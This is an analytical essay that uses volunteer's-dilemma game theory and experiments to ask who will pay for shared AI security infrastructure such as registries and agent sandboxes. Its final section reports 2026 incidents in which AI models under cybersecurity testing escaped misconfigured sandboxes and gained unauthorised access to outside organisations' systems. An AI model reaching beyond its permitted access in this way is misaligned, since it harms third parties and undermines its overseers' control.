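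This equilibrium exists only if every firm's ratio is greater than Q. That is always true with two firms, but in larger groups one firm's small advantage can rule the equilibrium out. If nine of the ten firms in the original example had a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth could run the registry for $900,000 instead of $1 million, there would be no equilibrium in which all ten randomize, and the figure of 0.46 would no longer apply.

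The rival prediction is that A supplies the registry. A's lower cost makes it the obvious candidate, and the economist Thomas Schelling thought people use such clues to coordinate without talking. Diekmann shows that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how players choose among equilibria also selects the one in which the strongest player volunteers, provided the others are equally weak. The results of his experiment with pairs of students fit this prediction better than the mixed equilibrium.

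If A supplies the registry, the three firms together gain $5.4 million, compared with an expected $3.4 million in the mixed equilibrium. All of the improvement goes to B and C, a result Diekmann calls the "strength of weakness". A gets $1.4 million either way, so it loses nothing on average by supplying the registry, though it would still prefer that B or C did.

A firm can also have a low ratio because it gains more than the others, even if its costs are no lower. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but they have different implications for who should pay. If costs are equal, the group's joint gain is the same whichever firm supplies the registry, though a bank with a great deal at stake may be the easiest to persuade.

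### Splitting the bill

If two firms both volunteered, they would more plausibly build one registry and share the cost than build two. Weesie and Franzen analysed this version, in which the cost c is divided equally among the firms that volunteer. Suppose again that each of n identical firms volunteers with probability p.

1. A firm that holds back gains b(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>) on average, as before.
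2. The firms together pay c whenever at least one volunteers, so their expected bill is c(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>). Each firm bears 1/n of this on average, and pays only when it volunteers. A volunteer's expected share is therefore c(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>)/(np).
3. Volunteering and holding back are worth the same when np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup> = r(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>).

The left side of the last equation is the chance that exactly one firm volunteers, and the right side is r times the chance that at least one does. So if r is 0.5 and the registry gets built, there is an even chance that a single firm is paying for all of it.

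For the ten firms, p rises from 0.074 to 0.128, and the chance that nobody supplies the registry falls from 0.46 to 0.25. The expected joint gain rises from $10 million to $14.2 million. Duplicate registries no longer waste any money, so the remaining shortfall from the ideal $19 million comes entirely from the times when nobody volunteers. This can still happen in larger groups, even though each firm's share of the cost could become tiny, because a firm has to consider that it might be the only volunteer. With r at 0.5, the chance that nobody volunteers approaches 0.28 as the group grows.

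Sharing the cost also answers Harsanyi's objection to the mixed equilibrium. A firm can guarantee itself at least $1 million by always volunteering, but it now earns an average of $1.42 million in the equilibrium.

The volunteers could draw lots for who pays instead of dividing the bill. A firm that cares only about its average gain would be equally willing to volunteer under either arrangement, while a firm that dislikes risk would be more willing if the volunteers divided the bill. All ten firms would do better still to commit in advance to a draw that includes everyone, because one of them would then always pay. Weesie and Franzen note that players would choose this before the game begins. Getting the selected firm to honour the result would be difficult.

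Sharing might also reduce the total cost, for example if each firm checked the kind of package it knew best. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) models a strong version of this and finds that larger groups can then be more likely to succeed. In the model, if a lone volunteer would pay a fraction r of the benefit, each of k volunteers pays r<sup>k</sup>. With r at 0.1, the chance of failure falls from about 1 in 8,000 for two firms to 1 in 850,000 for ten. With r at 0.5, the chance of failure still rises, from 11% for two firms to 23% for ten.

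This is a weak reason for optimism about a registry. In the first case, failure was already so unlikely that the improvement hardly matters. The assumed savings are also enormous. At r = 0.5, ten firms would pay about $2,000 each for a registry that one firm could supply for $1 million. Savings that large are more believable for whistleblowing, another of the model's applications, because retaliation becomes much harder once several employees have spoken up.

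### Paying again next year

A registry needs funding every year, and firms that expect to deal with each other again can sustain agreements that would fail if they dealt only once. Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, asked how much players must care about the future to sustain a given number of volunteers. The players use a "grim trigger", in which cooperation ends for good if anyone breaks the agreement.

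With one volunteer per round, the players need no patience at all, since a sole supplier has no reason to quit even in a single round. The ten firms could therefore take turns, each paying $1 million once a decade. (According to *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, pairs of experimental subjects with equal costs mostly did take turns.)

In this model, cooperation requires the most patience when there are two volunteers, so a partnership of two large firms is harder to sustain than a single sponsor or a larger consortium. Each partner can save $500,000 this year by dropping out, and the registry will survive because the other is still willing to pay. With ten volunteers, dropping out saves a firm only $100,000, so a weaker threat is enough to prevent it. Amir and colleagues conclude that having everyone volunteer is the best arrangement overall, partly because it is fair.

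### When one supplier isn't enough

Suppose the registry needs two suppliers, each paying $1 million with no refund if the other doesn't appear. Each of the ten firms still gains $2 million if the registry opens. A firm's payment makes a difference only if exactly one other firm pays. If each rival pays with probability p, the chance of this is 9p(1 − p)<sup>8</sup>, which is never more than 0.39, but it would have to be at least 0.5 for the firm to justify paying. No firm therefore pays in the symmetric equilibrium, and the chance of failure rises from 0.46 with one required supplier to 1 with two.

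If the facility needs m suppliers, a firm is indifferent between paying and not paying when the probability that exactly m − 1 of its rivals pay equals its cost-to-benefit ratio, r. That probability is highest when each rival pays with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1), and no firm will contribute if r exceeds this maximum. When three of ten firms are needed, the maximum is 0.31. If each supplier's cost is a fifth of its benefit, there is an equilibrium where every firm pays 36% of the time and the facility fails to appear 23% of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody pays.

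Nöldeke and Peña proved that, in the best symmetric equilibrium, adding firms while the required number of suppliers stays fixed makes each firm less likely to contribute, makes the group less likely to succeed, and lowers each firm's expected payoff. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) summarises this result. Naming the suppliers still works. If the ten firms agree on two, neither will withdraw, because withdrawing would save it $1 million but lose it $2 million.

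Peña and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the group succeeds if no more than a fixed number of members shirk. In one of their examples, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left a way in. A rule that agents may install packages only from the registry could work similarly, if a few careless firms were tolerable but many would attract attackers. At the better of the two stable outcomes, each player becomes more likely to contribute as the group grows, because the same number of tolerated shirkers is a smaller share of the group. But expected payoffs fall, and a large group can reach that outcome only if it starts with nearly everyone contributing. Otherwise it moves towards everyone shirking.

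### Firms that don't know one another's costs

Banks don't publish what it would cost them to run a registry. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, compared groups by whether their members know one another's costs and whether they can watch one another act. He found that if costs are uncertain enough, a larger group may be more likely to supply the good.

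To see why, suppose one supplier is again enough and each firm gains $2 million if the infrastructure is supplied. Each firm knows its own cost, but its rivals know only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $2 million. A firm then pays only if its cost is below some cutoff, so no firm has to randomize. With ten firms, the cutoff is about $350,000. The average ratio of cost to gain is still 0.5, so the result can be compared with the earlier cases.

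| Number of firms | Nobody supplies: known costs, each supplier pays in full | Nobody supplies: known costs, suppliers split the bill | Nobody supplies: private costs, each supplier pays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

A larger group is more likely to include a firm that can run the registry for almost nothing, provided such firms can exist. If no firm could run it for less than $500,000, the chance of failure would approach 0.25 in very large groups instead of zero.

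Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) showed in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that no member's expected gain falls as the group grows, whatever that member's cost, even where the chance of success does fall. The chance of success is therefore a poor guide to how well members do. In very large groups, every member expects nearly as much as a lone player with the lowest possible cost would get, which in the example is the full $2 million. The average firm falls short of that by about $320,000 in a group of ten and $66,000 in a group of a hundred. But the group's total shortfall rises from $3.2 million to $6.6 million, and Battaglini and Palfrey prove that it grows without limit as members are added. A trade association should therefore have more reason to organise a large group than any one member has to ask for it.

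### Waiting for somebody else to act

Firms can usually wait a few months to see whether a competitor announces a registry, rather than all deciding once at the same time. If they know one another's costs, the ability to wait can solve the problem. Amir, Machowska and Tian report that in a 1993 model by Weesie, the player in the most favourable position volunteers at once.

The three unequal firms show how this can happen. Suppose the registry would be useful for only two years and each firm's $2 million benefit is spread evenly over them. After one year, B and C would no longer gain enough to justify spending $1 million, but A would still be willing to spend $0.6 million, so everyone can predict that A will pay then if nobody has paid before. B and C won't spend $1 million to get the registry a day sooner, so A may as well pay a day sooner itself. The same argument applies to each earlier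 day, back to the first.

Waiting is more attractive when each firm knows only its own cost, because another firm that hasn't acted might still have a low cost and pay. Bliss and Nalebuff modelled this in 1984 as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outlast the others. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses a version with separate rounds. Firms with the lowest costs pay in the first round. If nobody does, everyone learns that the remaining costs are higher, and firms with higher costs become willing to pay. As long as at least one firm's cost is below its benefit, somebody eventually pays, and the only loss is from the delay.

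The delay can be considerable. If each round of waiting reduces the value of future gains and costs by 5% for the ten firms with private costs, the first-round cutoff is only about $120,000. The chance that some firm pays in that round is 47%, compared with 86% if the firms had only one chance to act. The cumulative chance doesn't pass 86% until the sixth round. An observer who sees that no facility exists yet could easily mistake the delay for a permanent failure.

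In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, larger groups wait less overall. Each firm is less willing to pay as the group grows, but the additional potential suppliers more than make up for this, and the delay approaches zero as the group grows without limit. Reducing what firms lose by waiting lowers the chance that anyone acts in a given round.

If a facility needs several firms to pay, contributions can stop for good before there are enough. A few firms may pay, but if too few others follow, the rest may conclude that their rivals' costs must be high. The facility then never opens, even if enough firms would have gained from paying. Battaglini and Palfrey show that this can happen in every equilibrium of their model when some members may have costs above the benefit. So if a registry needs five sponsors, two early commitments don't guarantee the other three.

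### Asking for volunteers before anyone pays

A coordinator can prevent much of this waste without forcing anyone to contribute. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) describes a "volunteer-based organization", in which the coordinator asks each member whether it is willing to contribute. If enough are willing, the coordinator randomly selects exactly as many as the project needs. Otherwise, nobody contributes.

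In a draw among willing firms, each firm drawn has a reason to keep its word, because the project will fail without it. A draw among all members doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a facility needs three of ten firms, each would gain $1 million from it, and their private costs range up to $2 million. Joining the draw is worthwhile for every firm, since even the firm with the highest cost has an expected cost of only $600,000. But a firm with a cost of $1.4 million would refuse to pay if drawn, unless a contract bound it in advance.

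Asking first ensures that no firm pays for a project that fails and that no more firms pay than necessary. These protections make more firms willing to volunteer. In the one-supplier example with private costs, asking first would cut the chance of failure from 0.14 to 0.07. If the project needed two suppliers out of ten, the benefit were $2 million, and costs were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $2.5 million, asking first would raise the chance of success from 68% to 79%.

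The advantage of organising is greatest in large groups that need many contributors. In one case calculated by Battaglini and Palfrey, a project needs about 18 contributors from a group of 200, and no member contributes without a coordinator. In the same case, an organised group of 10,000 that needs about 500 contributors still has more than a 20% chance of success.

Even organised groups can fail if the required number of contributors grows faster than the group's size raised to the power 2/3. The chance of success then falls towards zero as the group grows, under any arrangement without side payments that relies on members to report their willingness honestly and contribute voluntarily. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large groups in this position need an authority that can compel members to contribute. A project that needs a fixed share of deployers, such as one in ten, would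 eventually face this problem, but one that needs a single supplier would not.

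## Checking the predictions against experiments

Experiments give some support to the prediction that each player volunteers less often in a larger group, but very little to the prediction that larger groups fail more often. People in large groups volunteer far more often than they would in the mixed equilibrium, so the 0.46 chance that ten firms have no registry is too high if firms behave like the participants.

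### Larger groups fail less often

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game for 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. The cost of volunteering was a quarter of the benefit (r = 0.25). Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but rounds without a volunteer became rarer, when the prediction was that they would become more common.

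*Application*, a reanalysis of the same data, fits a model in which players make mistakes. The table compares the model's estimates with the mixed equilibrium. The last column is calculated from the fitted volunteering rates.

| Players | Each volunteers: equilibrium | Each volunteers: fitted to the data | Nobody does: equilibrium | Nobody does: fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
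| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

In this model, known as a quantal response equilibrium, players usually pick the option that pays more, but they err more often when the two options pay nearly the same. Somebody who chose at random would volunteer half the time, so errors move everyone's rate towards 50%. They therefore increase volunteering in groups of six or more, where the equilibrium rate is low, and reduce it in pairs, where the rate is high. In a group of twelve, raising each player's rate by 8 percentage points cuts the chance of failure from 22% to 7%.

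Individuals differed from one another more than the model's errors alone can explain, so Goeree and colleagues also estimated versions in which some players enjoy volunteering more than others, or mind more when somebody else duplicates their effort.

Twenty rounds give people time to learn. Kopányi-Peuker tested a single decision instead, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each had two minutes to decide whether to volunteer. The benefit was €10, and the cost was €5 for some groups and €8 for others.

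| | 3 players | 15 players | 39 players | About 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered at €5 | 31% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| Equilibrium at €5 | 29% | 5% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Volunteered at €8 | 20% | 11% | 23% | 18% |
| Equilibrium at €8 | 11% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In groups larger than three, neither group size nor cost had a consistent effect. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the three-person groups had none at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher cost. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence for the largest groups is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The six groups of 15 at the higher cost were also somewhat lucky, since at a volunteering rate of 11%, about one such group in six should have no volunteer.

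### Online workers in teams of up to 300

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, ran the game in a real workplace. They paid people on a German crowdsourcing platform €0.90 to rate 30 online comments for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more, and promised every member of the team another €0.90 if at least one of them did so. Of the 2,142 workers who finished, 1,754 belonged to teams of 3, 30 or 300.

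Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes. A second run with 2,733 workers gave almost the same result. Afterwards, 93% of the workers correctly recalled the size of their team, so most hadn't overlooked it. Among workers whose choice affected only their own pay, 68% took the second task when it earned a bonus and 27% did when it earned nothing, so liking the work doesn't explain the volunteering alone.

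At these rates, a team of 300 is certain to get its bonus, but about 160 people do a job that needs only one. The first batch of comments took 14.5 minutes on average, so the team would waste nearly 40 hours of work.

Hillenbrand and colleagues also asked workers how likely it was that a teammate would volunteer. Workers who were more confident of this were more likely to volunteer themselves, by about half a percentage point for each extra point of confidence. The theory predicts the opposite, because a confident worker can leave the job to the teammate. The researchers call this behaviour conditional volunteering and suggest that people don't want to seem selfish, to themselves or to an employer, when they think others are helping. The cause could also run the other way, because people who have decided to volunteer may assume that others will too. If beliefs do drive behaviour, news that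 one bank intends to fund a registry could prompt a second bank to offer money, whereas in theory it would give the second bank a reason to hold back.

Hillenbrand and colleagues ran a further experiment with 338 people to test whether team size had mattered so little because of the purpose of the work. They told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings, so the task was only a way to earn the bonus. In this condition, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30, a significant drop. When the ratings would serve research, the figures were 73% and 64%, and the difference wasn't significant.

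This is weak evidence that purpose makes people ignore the size of the group. Volunteering fell in both conditions, by 17 points in one and 9 in the other. With roughly 85 people in each of the four cells, chance alone could easily produce that 8-point difference. Even at a 55% volunteering rate, a team of 30 would almost always have at least one volunteer.

### Who acts, and how soon

People differ widely in ways that averages don't show. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to find out how many want to be the one who helps. Everyone in a group of two to eight received $10 except one member. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help that person, and only the first to volunteer had to pay. Players had 30 seconds and could volunteer at the first instant. In some sessions, the experimenters named the donors to the whole room at the end.

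If people volunteered immediately when others could also have helped, Bergstrom and colleagues classified them as wanting to do the deed themselves. They used refusals when nobody else could help to estimate the share of people who would rather leave the deed undone.

| | $1, anonymous | $1, donors named | $4, anonymous | $4, donors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to be the one who helps | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
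| Won't help even if nobody else can | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |

Most of the remainder would help only as a last resort.

If 15% of firms wanted to be the one that pays, a group of ten would have an 80% chance of including at least one such firm. At 36%, the chance would be 99%. The calculation is the same as for the cautious firms in Guha's model, and the other firms could safely leave the work to the keen ones. Real firms may be less eager than this suggests, because keen volunteers in the experiment never had to pay for a duplicate.

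Naming donors seemed to make people more willing to help when the cost was low, but the rise from 15% to 19% at the higher cost is well within the margin of error, so publicity may do little to attract sponsors for an expensive facility. The people who refused even when nobody else could help weren't in a volunteer's dilemma, so firms like them shouldn't count towards n, the number of possible suppliers.

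*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment with 80 participants on how long bystanders wait to help. A "victim" began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders chose their waiting times in advance.

| Bystanders | Would help immediately | Would never help | Victims who got help |
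|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Adding a second bystander mostly made people delay helping rather than refuse. Victims were still more likely to get help in larger groups, because a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of people who never help. If 35% of people never help, a group of four will contain only such people about 1.5% of the time. Campos-Mercade concludes that the theory describes bystanders' behaviour well but mispredicts whether victims get help, because it assumes that everybody has the same motives.

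Campos-Mercade disagrees with Bergstrom and colleagues about what those motives are. No bystander in Campos-Mercade's experiment always helped at once, which is hard to reconcile with 15% to 36% of people wanting to be the one who helps. For a registry, this disagreement affects how long firms would wait more than whether they would get one, because a firm that wants to be the one to pay does so immediately, while a firm that is merely willing may hold out for months.

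A deadline can prompt people to stop waiting for someone else to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 2017 experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. An appeal for registry sponsors with no closing date lacks that prompt.

### Unequal costs, shared costs and repeated play

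When costs differ, the player with the lower cost volunteers less often in the mixed equilibrium. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, found the opposite. Their 144 students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six. The benefit was $1, and each player's cost in each round was $0.20 or $0.60. The table gives the results for pairs who knew each other's costs, with the last column calculated from the volunteering rates.

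| Costs in the pair | Low-cost player volunteered | High-cost player volunteered | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $0.20 | 51% | n/a | 24% |
| One of each | 92% | 16% | 7% |
| Both $0.60 | n/a | 37% | 40% |

In the mixed equilibrium for an unequal pair, the low-cost player would volunteer 40% of the time and the high-cost player 80%. The students' behavior was much closer to Diekmann's alternative prediction, in which the strongest player volunteers.

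More surprisingly, pairs in which one player had a high cost of volunteering and the other a low cost did better than pairs in which both had low costs. When the costs differed, both players could tell who ought to volunteer. The same was true in groups of six, where the volunteering rates imply that nobody would volunteer 8% of the time when costs were mixed and 17% of the time when all were low. A registry therefore has better prospects if one bank is clearly best placed to run it than if several are equally suitable.

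The theory's predictions are also least accurate when two firms are equally suitable. In the equilibrium, each member of a low-cost pair volunteers 80% of the time, so nobody acts in only 4% of rounds, but the students' behaviour implies 24%. Pairs in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues also volunteered less than predicted. So the theory underestimates the chance that someone volunteers in a large group, but it can overestimate that chance for a facility with only two likely sponsors.

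When players knew only their own cost, the overall rate of volunteering rose from 37.5% to 46.5%. This fits the theory, but the groups gained nothing because the extra volunteers mostly duplicated one another. Students who knew the whole group's costs earned about $2.40 more over a session, where earnings averaged about $20. Disclosure helped most clearly in pairs with unequal costs. The chance that nobody acted in such a pair was about 15% when costs were hidden, twice as high as when both players knew them. Organisers should therefore try to get banks to say roughly what a registry would cost them to run.

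Weesie and Franzen tested whether people volunteer more when volunteers split the cost. They mailed questionnaires to students in Berne and received usable replies from 465, whom they assigned to groups of two, four or eight. When volunteering cost 40% of the benefit, sharing raised the volunteering rate from 46% to 66% in pairs and from 24% to 41% in groups of four. In groups of eight, the rate barely changed (24% without sharing and 22% with it). When volunteering cost 80% of the benefit, sharing raised the rate at every group size, including from 15% to 29% in groups of eight. Each percentage is based on only 33 to 45 students, so the individual comparisons are rough.

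At these rates, sharing would raise the chance that someone in a group of eight supplies the good from 73% to 94% when the good is expensive, but leave it just under 90% when the good is cheap. In the equilibrium, by contrast, cost sharing nearly halves the chance that no one does in a group of ten firms. If firms already volunteer more often than the equilibrium rate, sharing can prevent fewer failures, and more of its value comes from avoiding duplicate payments.

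Real firms would also face the decision every year. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, players took turns less reliably when their costs differed than when their costs were equal. The low-cost player was more likely to volunteer, but when the same player always had the higher cost, behaviour varied widely between pairs. Contrary to the theory's prediction, players also didn't take turns reliably when the higher cost was assigned at random each round. A rota therefore looks most promising for firms with similar costs. If one firm can always supply the infrastructure most cheaply, making it pay every year is efficient but not fair, and players seem to resolve that conflict in different ways.

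### A revised estimate for ten firms

Kopányi-Peuker's groups of 15 with a €5 cost are the closest match to the ten deployers in the registry example, because the groups are similar in size and the cost is also half the benefit. If each of the ten firms volunteers 20% of the time, as those players did, the chance that none volunteers is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.11. The registry is then 89% likely to be supplied, and two firms volunteer on average.

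| Each firm volunteers | Source of the rate | No registry | One registry | Two or more | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | Mixed equilibrium | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | $10.0 million |
| 11% | Groups of 15, cost of €8 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 | $12.7 million |
| 20% | Groups of 15, cost of €5 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.62 | $15.9 million |
| 53% | Online workers | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.99 | $14.7 million |

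At 20%, the ten firms are almost six times as likely to build too many registries as to build none, but having none still costs more on average. It costs the firms $19 million each time it happens, or $2 million on average, while duplicates waste an average of $1.1 million. Duplication becomes the larger loss once there are 13 firms. A hundred firms volunteering at this rate would build about 20 registries and waste $19 million.

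The value of agreeing on a supplier falls from $9 million to $3.1 million, so an agreement would still be worthwhile if it cost less than that to negotiate. Firms that volunteer 20% of the time already do nearly as well as they could without coordinating, since even the best common rate, 28%, would yield only $16.5 million. Firms could recover part of the $3.1 million more simply if those that volunteered found one another in time and split the bill for a single registry, which would raise the expected joint gain to $17 million.

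### From students and gig workers to companies

None of these experiments had firms as players, and the sums at stake were tiny. Raising the cost of helping from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the share of people who wouldn't help even when nobody else could. But that change also raised the cost relative to the benefit, as did the higher cost in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, so neither experiment shows what happens when both run to millions and their ratio stays the same.

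Training in economics may also affect whether people volunteer. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, the odds that an economics student would volunteer were less than half those for other students, after controlling for sex, location and group size. Companies employ many people with this training to control their budgets, and managers may have to explain to shareholders why they paid for something a rival might have supplied. However, Healy and Pate found no overall difference between business or economics majors and other participants.

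Rivalry gives companies a reason not to volunteer that players in the laboratory largely lacked. Kopányi-Peuker's non-volunteers mostly said they had expected somebody else to volunteer, and denied holding back for fear of ending up worse off than the others. A free rider's extra €5 did not harm the volunteer, but a bank that saves $1 million can spend it on competing with the bank that paid.

A company's decision also involves several people. A security engineer who wants a safe catalogue may be as willing to volunteer as the online workers were, but has to persuade whoever controls the money. If 53% of firms had an engineer who proposed funding the registry and managers approved one proposal in five, only about 11% of firms would volunteer. The chance of no registry would then be about 0.3.

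The most serious weakness of the 89% estimate is that it treats the ten decisions as independent. That assumption is reasonable for strangers at separate computers, but competing firms read the same news, hire the same consultants and cut their budgets in the same recessions. Suppose each firm would volunteer 40% of the time in a good year and never in a bad one, and that half of all years are bad. The average rate is still 20%, but the chance that no firm supplies the registry rises from 11% to 50%. An industry can therefore have many willing firms on average and still leave a facility unfunded for years at a time.

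Other differences favour companies. The players in these experiments couldn't talk to one another, and most had to decide without knowing whether anyone else had already acted. A firm about to spend $1 million can ask its competitors about their plans or announce its own. Real firms should therefore build fewer duplicates than the table suggests, at least if they check what others are doing before they spend.

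Finally, every participant in the laboratory learned the benefit, the cost and the size of the group, and then had to choose whether to volunteer. Most companies will never face that choice about a registry unless somebody puts it to them, and a firm that never considers volunteering won't do it. If only three of the ten firms discussed it and each volunteered 20% of the time, there would be no registry 51% of the time. A trade association could put the choice to the other seven for little more than the price of a letter stating the cost, the likely benefit and a deadline for replying.

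## Who supplies sandboxes and audits, and what is missing

Several organisations already give away sandbox software that any deployer can use, so there is no shortage of volunteers to supply it. The gaps are in maintaining the software and in configuring it, which each user has to do correctly. A thorough audit of one popular model would help every firm that deploys it, but no deployer can commission one without the developer's permission, however much it is willing to pay.

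### Sandbox software

One organisation can write a sandbox program and everyone else can copy it, so one supplier is enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, became a supplier because it needed sandboxes for its own tests and found the existing ones too limited. Some could run Python code safely but did not let the agent use files or the internet.

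UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents three free plugins that AISI built for Inspect, its open-source program for testing models. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it to run the model's code, so testers can tighten or replace the sandbox without rebuilding the rest of the test. The simplest plugin is for getting started quickly, and the strictest puts the agent in a separate virtual machine for high-risk tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the plugins with AISI's help, as have METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI models.

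Deployers that want to run agents, rather than test models, have other options.

| Software | Who maintains it | What it does | The maintainer's own reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect sandbox plugins | AISI and Meridian Labs | Isolate agents during tests | AISI runs such tests itself |
| Agent Sandbox | The Kubernetes community, including Google | Creates and manages sandboxes for agents | Google sells a managed version |
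| Sandbox Runtime | Anthropic | Limits which files and network addresses a program can reach | Anthropic uses it in its coding agent, Claude Code |

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes (2026) describes Agent Sandbox as a community project that anyone building AI platforms can join. Google Cloud develops the code in the open and offers Agent Sandbox on its own cloud, with features that make sandboxes start faster. Anthropic released its runtime as open source in *Beyond permission prompts*. Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, maintains the plugins for the cloud services Daytona and Modal, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*.

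The gains to these suppliers are hard to quantify, but Google and Anthropic evidently thought the software worth paying for. AISI is a public body, so its motives may be broader. This is the strongest argument for leaving sandbox software to firms' own interest. The firms could have waited for one another to pay, but each had a product that needed a sandbox soon, and waiting would have delayed it. The suppliers all let non-payers use the basic code, although Google can charge for running it.

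There is some evidence of duplication. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, says that much of the infrastructure around evaluations is "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation." Apollo Research had built its own testing framework, but dropped it after a three-month trial of Inspect, whose secure sandboxes would have taken Apollo months to build. The evidence is weaker for deployers. A Google product manager quoted by Kata Containers called Agent Sandbox an alternative to the "bespoke or generic" platforms currently in use, but he was promoting his own product and gave no figures.

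Some duplication is useful because separately written sandboxes are less likely to share a flaw, but they can still depend on the same underlying software. Agent Sandbox leaves isolation to other open-source programs such as gVisor and Kata Containers (Kubernetes, *Agent Sandbox*). Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's account of its own systems, notes that the Claude.ai website also uses gVisor. A serious flaw in gVisor could therefore affect both Anthropic's users and a bank running Agent Sandbox with gVisor.

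### Money for upkeep

The main weakness is on the fourth question, whether the good needs continuing upkeep. Inspect has a companion library, Inspect Evals, with more than 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers must also configure the sandboxes in which many of those tests run. They asked AISI to increase their capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. Instead, budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced it to 1.2, according to their appeal for donations on the funding site Manifund. AISI's contract was worth £53,000 for three months, or about £212,000 a year at that rate. A large AI developer could easily afford this, but a bank might gain too little from a library of general tests to pay for it alone.

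An engineer who writes sandbox features for Inspect was raising money on Manifund a month at a time while looking for long-term funding. Meridian Labs had based two of its packages on the engineer's work. Open-source licences allow this, and Meridian's versions are useful to others. Still, several groups can benefit from work like this without any of them arranging to keep funding it.

Two appeals are weak evidence of a general shortage. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, and METR contributes to it and has built its own platform on top of it. Employers therefore pay for much of the upkeep when their staff fix what they need. They have less reason to do work that benefits everyone a little, such as keeping 200 tests compatible with each new version.

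### Configuration

A bank that installs good sandbox software still has to decide what its agent may reach. UK AISI's guidance separates this into three choices: which tools the agent can use, how strongly to protect the machine it runs on, and which parts of the network it can contact. Users of Claude Code's sandbox likewise specify the permitted directories and network addresses, according to Anthropic's documentation. The supplier can't make these choices for everyone. AISI designed its *inspect_k8s_sandbox* plugin around its own systems and warns that other organisations may have to adapt it.

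Safe defaults can reduce the work. Google's managed version supports a "default-deny" network policy, which blocks all connections except those the user allows. Defaults can also fail. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that could let a sandboxed program send requests outside when the user had listed no permitted websites, a setting that users might reasonably have expected to block them all. A user reported the bug, and Anthropic released a patch. That one patch was enough for all users, though they had to install it to benefit.

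Configuration is therefore mostly a private matter. A bank that pays to configure its sandbox gets most of the protection, so it gains nothing by waiting for a rival to configure its own, and there is no volunteer's dilemma. Where banks' agents exchange data, configuration becomes a weakest-link good, which is not a volunteer's dilemma either.

### One supplier and four AI companies

The clearest evidence about shared sandboxes comes from tests that AI developers ran on their own models in 2026. The developers relied on environments built by an outside firm, which put them in much the same position as deployers who buy a shared service.

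Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Anthropic's models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The security firm Irregular had supplied the test environments. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another environment Irregular had built. The instructions in all four said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported that neither it nor Irregular had known this.

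Irregular ran the tests that led to incidents at both Meta and Google, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Meta disclosed its incident in early August, and Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, attributed it to an error by Meta's evaluation partner. Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September. Sabin reported that a spokesperson traced them to the same security issues as those at the other companies. OpenAI had blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for incidents of its own.

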